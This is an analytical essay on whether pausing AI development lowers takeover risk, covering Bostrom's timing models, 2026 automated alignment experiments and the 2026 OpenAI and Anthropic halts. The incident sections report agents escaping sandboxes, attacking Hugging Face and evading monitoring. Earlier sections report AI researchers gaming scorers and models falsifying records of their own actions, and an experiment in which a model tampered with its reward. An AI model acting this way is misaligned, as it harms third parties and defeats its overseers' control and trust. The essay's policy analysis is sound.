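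With an exponent of 0.15, most of the benefit would come early. A six-month pause would remove 39% of the risk, one year 45%, two years 50% and ten years 61%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise assumes rapid early safety gains in his model of how long to wait. But the formula probably overstates the benefit of short pauses, because some experiments take months however many people and chips are available, and a company cannot move most of its staff to alignment immediately.

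Greenblatt thinks a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it reduced takeover risk by far less than half. If the delay does as much harm as the death of 0.5% of humanity, and only people alive today count, he thinks it needs to remove only about one fortieth of the risk. For someone who starts from Barnett's 4% and counts only deaths from extinction, the same delay would have to remove about an eighth of the risk.

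### Alignment work on existing models

Whether alignment can advance while AI capabilities stay fixed is partly an empirical question, and several experiments from 2026 provide evidence. In all of them, AIs did the research, as they would in a late pause.

The most extensive one, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, freely available models. These behaviours included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (telling users what they already believe) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success without doing what the user wants). For each behaviour, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and sent the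 result to a separate evaluator. It could then see its score and the other copies' results before trying again. The copies were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and methods that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities did not count.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, over three to five benchmarks. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a benchmark that Claude had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

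Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. Claude overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors Claude, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The more important result for judging a pause is that the models behaved much better after two days of research, although nobody had made them more capable. Alignment and capability are evidently separable for failures of this kind, whether or not Belrose's claim holds in general.

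In a smaller experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 reached 72%. This is encouraging for the plan of having each generation of AIs align the next, but the two models were almost equally capable (156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks). The step from a human-level AI to a superintelligence would be much larger.

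The 72% also suggests there is still work to do on current models. In 2023, Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned. She did not count its vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that manipulate a model into saying something harmful) as misalignment, because even a well-meaning person can be manipulated. Her definition would exclude jailbreaks from the ten failures, but presumably not deception or power seeking.

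An earlier Anthropic experiment, from April 2026, came closer to the central difficulty of alignment, which is that humans will have to supervise AIs smarter than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues imitated this situation by having a weak model teach a stronger one. They scored the student 0 if it did no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct answers to learn from. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

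When Wen and colleagues tried one of Claude's better methods on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had applied the method badly. Barnett and Belrose could cite this as an example of research going wrong without access to the newest systems. But Sonnet 4 already existed, so researchers could have kept working on the problem during a pause. However, no amount of research at a fixed level of capability can fully settle whether a method that works on today's best model will still work on a much more capable one.

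Claude's role in these experiments makes the timing of a pause important. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) likewise built an AI agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with minimal human help. If development had stopped at GPT-4, nobody would have had automated researchers this good. Belrose was probably right that an early pause would have set alignment research back a great deal, but this is also a reason to prefer Greenblatt's late pause.

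### Research without a score

All these tasks had a numerical measure of success, which much of alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the AIs that did the research had no wish to deceive anyone. Its main concern is tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. An example is deciding how much a good result on an honesty test implies about an AI that could take over. Nobody can safely test this by giving such an AI the chance to take over.

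AI mistakes may also be harder to spot than human ones. Developers train AIs on human approval, so the remaining errors tend to be ones human reviewers miss. Copies of one model have the same training and probably the same blind spots, so a hundred studies by them may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. This weakens the effort calculation, which treats every hour of work as equally informative.

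In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. For much of the nineteenth century, physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They gave up the idea after experiments and Einstein's theory undermined it. Bowkis and colleagues write that in alignment, a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone notices the mistake. Barnett's feedback loop has the same limit, because it works only for faults that show up while an AI is still too weak to do irreparable harm. An AI that behaves well until it can take over would give people no useful feedback before it was too late, with or without a pause.

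The automated researchers of 2026 already produce misleading results. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported depended on cheating, but they warn that an AI that optimized harder for a high score might manipulate the evaluation itself. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, Claude used tricks that none of the researchers had predicted. For example, it worked out some hidden test answers by submitting both possible answers to a question and comparing the scores.

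AIs seem to do worse when they have to design a whole study. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three leading AI agents in 13 areas of computer science and found that their greatest weakness was experimental rigour. The agents fabricated some results, and their papers fell well short of the standard of top conferences. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, Si, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave AIs research context comparable to what human researchers had, and found that the AIs often did not reach the same key decisions. This result is less worrying, because a different decision is not necessarily worse.

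If these weaknesses persist until AIs can automate AI R&D, people will need time to check what the AIs produce. A takeoff of a few months would leave very little time for this. In a two-year pause, people could repeat important experiments, have models from different companies review each other's work, and build better tests. Wen and colleagues already consider designing good tests the main bottleneck, now that AIs can propose and try out ideas so easily. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests that automated researchers could help by testing and improving the methods humans use to evaluate AI work. A pause seems more valuable for this checking than for producing more research, which AIs could probably do quickly.

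### How long a pause would have to last

Greenblatt thinks two extra years would be enough because he expects AIs to do a great deal of research in that time. His estimate would be too optimistic if the important experiments turned out to be slow. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training. They expect some harder failures to appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and they expect that researchers will need many such runs to measure these failures reliably. If each trial took a week, researchers could run many at once, but in two years they could use earlier results to plan new trials only about a hundred times.

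Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods cannot succeed, so two more years of improving them would presumably leave the risk almost unchanged. Researchers would first have to find a fundamentally different way to build AI, and nobody knows how long that would take, though decades seem more plausible than years. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of theirs, defended a long halt in the 2023 debate, and Alexander could imagine that ever tighter limits on computing would gain "a few decades".

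Their own institute had years to work on theory and admits that it failed, which is a reason to doubt that the decades would be well spent. One reader of Belrose's essay replied that if alignment is as hard as the institute believes, any single approach was likely to fail, so the institute's failure is weak evidence about whether today's methods work. That is a fair defence of the institute's pessimism, but it doesn't show that a longer search would succeed. Researchers could at least test new theories on far better models than the institute had before 2020.

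In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett called an indefinite pause substantially worse than a brief one. A long pause may also be impossible. In the 2026 forum post *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, antra, a pseudonymous contributor to the research group Anima Labs, guessed that restrictions on training new AIs could last no more than three or four years before someone broke them. That would be long enough for the pause Greenblatt wants, but probably not for finding a new way to build AI.

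## How do formal models treat the effect of waiting?

Even if safety research made good progress during a pause, the pause could still be a mistake, because people whom advanced AI might have saved would die in the meantime. Several researchers have built mathematical models of how long to wait and how much risk to accept when the wait ends. The most detailed model is in Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He counts only the interests of people who are alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In his model, the catastrophe is everyone dying, so his probabilities are more comparable to Barnett's 4% for extinction than to Greenblatt's 30% for takeover.

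Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that a successful launch would give people of every age the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 years without superintelligence. If the launch has probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%.

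The 97% figure is not a recommendation to accept that much risk, because the test leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower. The test also treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as valuable as 40, although few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they had left. The result also depends on superintelligence curing ageing. If it added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. When a LessWrong reader objected to the 97%, Bostrom replied that calling such a risk acceptable could be highly misleading, and that he built the later models to include some of what this one omits.

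### When to stop waiting

In the next model, safety work lowers the risk over time. The risk is *p*0 for a launch today and *p*0·e^(−*kt*) for a launch after *t* years, where *k* is the rate of safety progress. At *k* = 0.1 the risk falls by about 10% a year, and at *k* = 0.69 it halves every year. People die at a yearly rate of *m*0 before the launch and *m*1 after it. Bostrom sets *m*0 to 1/40 and *m*1 to 1/1,400, which give the two life expectancies above.

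To find the best moment to launch, suppose the risk has fallen to *p* and compare what people gain and lose by waiting slightly longer, measured per year of waiting. The risk falls by *kp*, and since a successful launch is worth 1/*m*1 years of life, this gains *kp*/*m*1 years. People also live through the extra year itself. On the other side, a proportion *m*0 of them die before the launch, and each loses a 1 − *p* chance of living 1/*m*1 years. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain equals the loss:

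*kp*/*m*1 + 1 = *m*0(1 − *p*)/*m*1

Multiplying by *m*1 and solving for *p* gives the stopping rule:

risk at launch = (*m*0 − *m*1) / (*k* + *m*0)

Bostrom reaches the same result in his Appendix A by writing life expectancy as a function of the launch date and setting its derivative to zero. His formula for the best wait, with this section's *k* in place of his *r*, is (1/*k*) × ln[*p*0(*k* + *m*0)/(*m*0 − *m*1)]. This is the time the risk takes to fall from *p*0 to the value in the stopping rule. If the risk is already below that value, launching at once is best. With no safety progress, *k* is zero and the value in the stopping rule is 1 − *m*1/*m*0, the same 97% as before.

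Here is what the rule implies for someone who thinks a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone.

| *k* | Yearly fall in risk | Stopping rule | Best wait | People who die during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 0.1 | About 10% | 19% | 9.5 years | 21% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 9% |
| 2.3 | 90% | 1% | 1.7 years | 4% |

The published tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* closely match the formula, giving 9.4 years when risk falls by exactly 10% a year and 3.9 years when it falls by 50%. The entry for an initial risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year seems to be a misprint, because it gives 14.3 years while the formula gives about 31.

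Faster safety progress always lowers the risk that people should accept at launch, but it does not always lengthen the wait. When progress is very fast, the risk soon becomes so small that more people would die waiting than the extra safety would save. When progress is very slow, each year removes too little risk to make up for that year's deaths. Starting from a 50% risk, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, at a *k* of roughly 0.08. Below a *k* of about 0.024, people should launch immediately and accept the 50% risk. This follows from the assumptions, since those who wait will die anyway and the odds hardly improve, though it seems perverse to many readers.

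The assumed death rate makes short waits look worse than they are. Bostrom chose 1/40 because people have about 40 years left on average, but most will die in old age, so far fewer than one in 40 will die next year. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day means that about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. Using 0.8% as *m*0 increases the best wait at *k* = 0.69 from 3.9 to 5.6 years and lowers the risk at launch from 3% to 1%. For waits of several decades, 0.8% would be too low because the people alive today would be getting older.

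The death rate also varies a lot between people, and Bostrom points out that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy. Under the stopping rule, an 80-year-old might reasonably want to launch this year. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate *m*1, so *m*0 − *m*1 is zero, and for now they have no reason to accept any risk that another year of safety work would reduce.

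Bostrom then makes the model more realistic in three steps. He discounts future years by 3% a year, then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, and finally assumes that people are somewhat averse to gambling with their lives. The table shows how the best length of wait changes with each step, again starting from a risk of 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | With discounting | And better life after launch | And risk aversion |
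|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29.1 years | None | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

If safety progress is fast, people who disagree about these choices of values can still agree on a pause of three or four years. If it is slow, the recommended wait can range from none to nearly three decades, depending on those choices.

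### A short pause after the system exists

Bostrom recognises that a constant *k* is unrealistic. Before anyone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence, researchers can study only weaker systems, and he assumes that this work reduces the risk by 5% or 10% a year. Once AGI exists, researchers can examine it directly and use it to help with their work, so he assumes that the rate rises to 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and is 25% a year for the following year. By then the easiest problems are solved, so the rate drops to 5% or 10% for five years and then to 2% indefinitely.

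On this schedule, the risk falls by 48% in the first 1.3 years after AGI becomes available. If the rate then drops to 5% a year, the next five years remove another 12% of the risk that existed when AGI became available. This is why a short, late pause does so well in the model. Suppose AGI is five years away, researchers reduce the risk by 10% a year until then, and a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. The risk would be 30% when AGI arrived, and the best pause would last 1.3 years and reduce it to 15%. If the risk today were 20%, the best pause would last 3.6 months, and if it were 1%, there would be no reason to pause.

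Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in Bostrom's results because he assumes that progress slows at those points. If he had assumed a longer period of fast progress, the best pause would often have been longer. Two years on his schedule would remove about half of the risk, which matches the more optimistic end of Greenblatt's estimate for a two-year pause. Both figures are guesses, so the match is little evidence for either.

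Bostrom also considers what would happen if people could speed up the development of AGI. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20%, it would be best to build AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before launching it. He sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It leaves a risk at launch of about 10%, compared with 8% if development takes the full five years and people then pause for 3.6 months. The faster plan scores better in his model because fewer people die of other causes before the launch. The slower plan is better if the only goal is to make a catastrophe less likely.

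A pause in this model also differs from a halt to training, because the dangerous system already exists and its developers are only delaying its release. In the model, all of the risk from AI comes at launch, so the system cannot do any harm while researchers test it. That assumption is questionable for a violent takeover, because an AI capable of one might escape from the laboratory or take control of it. If this could happen at any time during the pause, each month of testing would carry some risk, and it might be safer to stop development earlier, before the system could succeed in a takeover.

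### Launching when the tests come back

Unlike the models above, Bostrom's last version does not assume that people know the risk. When AGI arrives, its true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth. The system's probability of failing the test equals its current risk, so a very dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes.

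The first test would come about two months into the initial burst, when the average risk over the seven possibilities had fallen from 50% to 40%. People should then lower their estimate to about 24% if the system passed, or raise it to about 64% if it failed. They would launch or keep working depending on the results so far. In Bostrom's simulations, this approach leads to early launches when the system keeps passing and longer waits when it keeps failing, and it does better on average than any pause of a fixed length.

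The testing model is weak because it assumes that a dangerous AI fails tests at the expected rate. A deceptive AI that recognized a test might pass nearly every time, and each pass would make people more confident in it. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge would let the results change their decision.

### The person-affecting assumption

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that only existing people matter. Bostrom cites an earlier model, published by Binder in 2021, that is about the survival of humanity instead of individuals. Waiting is then much less harmful, because the only danger it adds is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered disease, destroys humanity first. If that chance is *h* a year, the same reasoning as before gives a risk at launch of *h*/(*k* + *h*). With *h* at 0.1% and *k* at 0.1, people should wait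 until the risk is about 1%. Starting from 50%, that would take 39 years, compared with 9.5 years and a risk of 19% when only the lives of existing people count.

Binder also saw a danger in safety research. A government that fears for its own survival will accept more risk than is best for humanity. If researchers share a technique that makes AI somewhat safer, the risk may fall just enough for such a government to launch when it would otherwise have waited.

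Valuing future people, even less than present ones, can lead to a different conclusion from Bostrom's. A LessWrong reader tested his model by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with *k* at 0.1, this would extend the wait from 9.5 years to about 20 and cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 7%.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström considers it reckless to count only existing people, and he doubts that doing so reflects what those people want. He thinks most of them, if asked, would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He argues that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a condition that Bostrom doesn't discuss. He also accuses Bostrom of encouraging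 haste while leaving himself able to disown the conclusion by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

Bostrom gave roughly that answer to similar criticism on LessWrong. He wrote that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more complex and plausible view whose parts are useful to study separately. He also thinks the person-affecting view describes governments better than the alternative does, because they spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. That seems right, and it means that the risks at launch in Bostrom's tables are too high for anyone who cares even moderately about what happens after their death. Bostrom had planned a second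 analysis including future generations, but said he might never write it.

Repeating the model's calculation each year would not lead to endless delay, provided safety work progresses as expected. If the best wait is three years now, the same calculation next year, for everyone then alive, would give two years because the risk would be lower. This answers another reader's objection that people would decide to wait three more years each time.

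A better objection is that Bostrom does not estimate how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He does calculate the effect of a lower death rate, and says that waiting 50 years to launch AGI might make sense if people could expect a 90% drop in age-related decline within five years. But most of his results assume no such breakthrough, so anyone who expects one should favor a longer wait than his tables show.

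In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) uses an economic model to weigh income growth from AI against the risk of human extinction, and asks when people should continue with rapid AI progress and when they should stop. An earlier working paper by Jones assumes that AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. If people's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their income, they should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value a little faster, which is a common assumption in economics, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should not use the AI at all in either case.

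Bostrom's results look much less cautious mainly because he counts years of life. Someone who is already rich gains little from more money, but extra years remain valuable. Jones likewise finds that large extinction risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. His basic model has no safety research, so a pause gains only time. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include decisions about pausing. After he corrected an error in his code in August 2025, a pause was optimal under some assumptions.

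### How large a reduction is worth a year

These models suggest a way to make Barnett's word "meaningfully" more precise. A reduction in risk could count as meaningful if it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Greenblatt's threshold of one fortieth for a year's delay comes from a simple calculation of this kind. He expects a takeover to kill half of humanity on average, but counts it as equivalent to the death of three fifths because some survivors might be badly treated. With his 30% risk, the expected loss is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18% of humanity. If a year's delay is as bad as the death of 0.5% of humanity, its benefit equals its harm when it removes 0.5/18 of the risk. That is one thirty-sixth, which he rounds to one fortieth. The delay would have to lower the takeover risk from 30% to a little over 29%.

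The 0.5% is an assumption, and other values change the result considerably. The next table gives the proportion of the risk that a one-year delay must remove to break even, for Greenblatt's estimates and for Barnett's 4% risk of extinction.

| Yearly cost of delay | Greenblatt's estimates | Barnett's 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of humanity, as Greenblatt assumes | 3% | 13% |
| 0.8%, about today's death rate | 4% | 20% |
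| 2.5%, the death rate in Bostrom's model | 14% | 63% |

Greenblatt expects a two-year pause to remove between a third and a half of the risk. That is several times the reduction needed to justify the pause on his own figures, so the pause could still be worthwhile even if he has greatly overestimated its effect. The case is closer for someone who puts the initial risk at 4%. If the loss from waiting is 0.5% a year, a two-year pause would have to remove a quarter of the risk, which is less than Greenblatt expects. If the loss equals today's death rate, the pause would have to remove 40%, which is within his range. At 2.5% a year, the loss over two years would exceed the entire risk, so no pause of that length could be worthwhile.

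Barnett could accept all of this arithmetic, because his first argument is that a pause would hardly lower the risk, which in these models means that *k* would be close to zero during a pause. The models cannot show that he is wrong, because *k* is an assumed input. In all of Bostrom's versions *k* is zero or more, so waiting never raises the risk, though Bostrom lists many ways in which a real pause could go wrong and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Nobody has measured *k*. The experiments with automated researchers show that some kinds of bad behaviour can become much rarer within days, but there is no accepted way to convert this into a yearly fall in the probability of a takeover.

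Uncertainty about *k* gives someone who thinks the risk is high a reason to wait. Suppose the risk is 50% and *k* could be either 0.01 (slow progress) or 0.69 (fast progress). In Bostrom's basic model, waiting 3.9 years would reduce life expectancy by 37 years if progress is slow, but increase it by about 530 years if progress is fast. A 7% chance of fast progress would be enough to justify the wait.

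There is much less to gain from waiting if the risk starts at 4%. If progress were fast, the same wait would reduce the risk to about 0.3%, but life expectancy would fall by about 74 years at Bostrom's death rate and rise by only about 13 years at today's. Barnett's second argument, that the risk is small enough to accept, could therefore hold for existing people even if his first is wrong.

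## What did the AI pauses of 2026 show?

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of their work after their models broke into real computer systems. These halts are the closest thing to a direct observation of what a pause does. But they provide little evidence about the rate of safety progress in Bostrom's models, because each lasted only days or weeks and stopped only some of one company's work, and no similar company carried on unchanged for comparison. The misbehaviour that prompted them also fell far short of a takeover. The halts can show whether people find and fix particular faults during a pause, but not whether a pause of several years would make a takeover less likely.

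### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and stay off the internet. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that one agent had set up without permission, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

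The agents at first seemed to have been after solutions to the exercises, The Decoder reported. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then investigated their motives with Redwood Research. Greenblatt and two METR employees spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week from 7 to 13 July, according to a copy of their report on beSpacific. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that, judging by their written reasoning, agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat on any of the exercises, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious. Some falsified records of their own actions, but agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

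The attack is most informative about opportunity, one of the four conditions for a takeover by force. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, but they got out and worked together for days. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

The evidence on motive is mixed. Greenblatt's summary describes no agent that wanted power over people. But hundreds of agents broke into another company for a goal as narrow as a good test score. Some of them joined to get credentials or computers that the group could share, which would be useful to an AI with almost any ambitious goal. Some agents ended their own runs on purpose to collect information for the others, which doesn't look like self-preservation. It does show that copies of a model may cooperate closely without being told to, and that would make a takeover easier.

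Human defences failed for several days, but OpenAI had deliberately weakened them by running the agents without the safeguards that protect its public products. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack. METR and Redwood could not check this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing how well the safeguards work.

The attack is only weak evidence that AI is capable of a violent takeover. Breaking into one technology company is very different from defeating a government that knows it is under attack, and nothing in the investigation concerned weapons or control of physical infrastructure.

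### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) gives two reasons for the company's first pause. One was the attack, and the other was early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model not involved in the attack, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

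Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon allowed this again in a limited, more secure form. It also halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

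The choice of models to halt was a little odd as a response to the attack. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking, so a halt confined to models meant for deployment would have missed it. The wider restrictions on running code were probably more relevant.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring. Before July, it had monitored mainly the training and internal uses that it considered most dangerous. By August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before Astra. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. When the system raised an alert about a serious breach, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could dismiss the alert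 within 30 minutes.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place. OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided when it had met them. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

*Path to Astra* also gives the most encouraging result from this period. On the hardest ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI gave models the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

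The pause probably explains little of this improvement. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running research projects, some of which changed the earliest stage of training, so much of the work must have begun before July. Astra was also compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face attack, rather than with the model mainly responsible. In addition, a company that designs a test around a known failure will tend to fix that failure first. The result shows that developers can make a more capable model much less likely to attempt one kind of attack, but Belrose and Barnett would probably expect ordinary development to achieve that too.

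OpenAI had earlier withdrawn another very persistent model from internal use after the model looked for ways out of its test environment. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of safeguards in the several weeks since it gave staff limited access again. The new controls may have worked, but several weeks of limited use would not reveal a rare failure.

### Anthropic's halts

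On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests. An outside company's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake. The harm was small, but the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, which is a bad sign for human defence. A few days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions in its own tests. Most were by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

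Anthropic responded by halting outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. For several weeks it also stopped using its riskier training environments for unreleased models. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company meanwhile built a system that blocks attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person, moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to follow new rules, such as checking the internet connection before every test. Outside and internal testing had resumed under these rules by 31 August. Most reinforcement learning had also resumed, but some risky environments were waiting for a manual review or a better version of the blocking system.

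An earlier freeze at Anthropic shows more clearly why a pause might help. It slowed one part of development, which gave the people who checked that part time to catch up. By spring 2026, the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In many of them, a model could earn a high score by cheating, and some tasks could not be solved any other way. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system and its checks. Reviewers flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, and Anthropic reinstated these only after fixing them.

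Anthropic later tested how much such faults matter by deliberately training a large model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less.

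This experiment is the closest thing in the episode to a comparison group, and it supports the idea that the faults found in April could have made models more dangerous. It doesn't measure how much safer the freeze made Anthropic's actual models, because the experimental model trained on an unusually bad selection of environments, while most environments in normal use had no known fault. Anthropic might also have found the faults without a freeze by hiring more reviewers or creating environments more slowly.

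The freeze did not find every fault. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks, and Anthropic suspects that the remaining faults contributed to the summer's incidents. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release tests had given no sign of misalignment this severe. This is a serious problem for any plan to end a pause when tests find nothing wrong, as in the last version of Bostrom's model.

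In early April, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers from training to safeguards and security. Teams could return to their normal work only after meeting strict criteria, which most had done by early summer. Greenblatt's estimate for a two-year pause depends on a much larger shift of staff, particularly towards alignment. Anthropic's example suggests that a company can move people quickly when it is worried, without stopping all training.

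### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run, a research model in training got around the restrictions on internet access and contacted another company's chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically, as it should have. Despite the 30-minute rule from August, staff were confused about whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

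OpenAI then paused any training, testing or other use of its most capable models that involved tools. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dated the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. But OpenAI linked the pause to the escape on 20 September in its incident report, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, also counted the pause from that day until it resumed on 1 October, 11 days later.

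During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. After July it had cut most connections to the internet but kept a few services online for tasks such as logging. The agents found flaws in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also escaped from isolated machines and found ways to communicate that should have been blocked. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and said that none of the routes to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

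The first pause left many faults in place, and a second, prompted by a fairly minor incident, exposed them within days. This is good evidence that a short halt can be productive if people use it to look for faults. It is also evidence that a system isn't trustworthy merely because its developers have just spent two weeks repairing it.

OpenAI relied on its most capable hacking models for this search, so a ban on all use of frontier models would have prevented it. That favours a pause like Greenblatt's, which would let researchers keep using the best models. It also favours pausing late, since weaker models would have found fewer flaws.

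OpenAI resumed training without access to the live internet, so its models now practise on stored copies of web pages. It will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* noted that the company has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve. Anthropic had made a similar change at the start of October, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti*.

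OpenAI has since introduced a central stop system, described in its *Control Room*, that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. This fixes the specific failure of 20 September, provided that someone decides to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* noted that OpenAI had published no independent results on how well the system works.

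Outside checks generally remain limited. In late October, METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The public had never heard about most of this activity.

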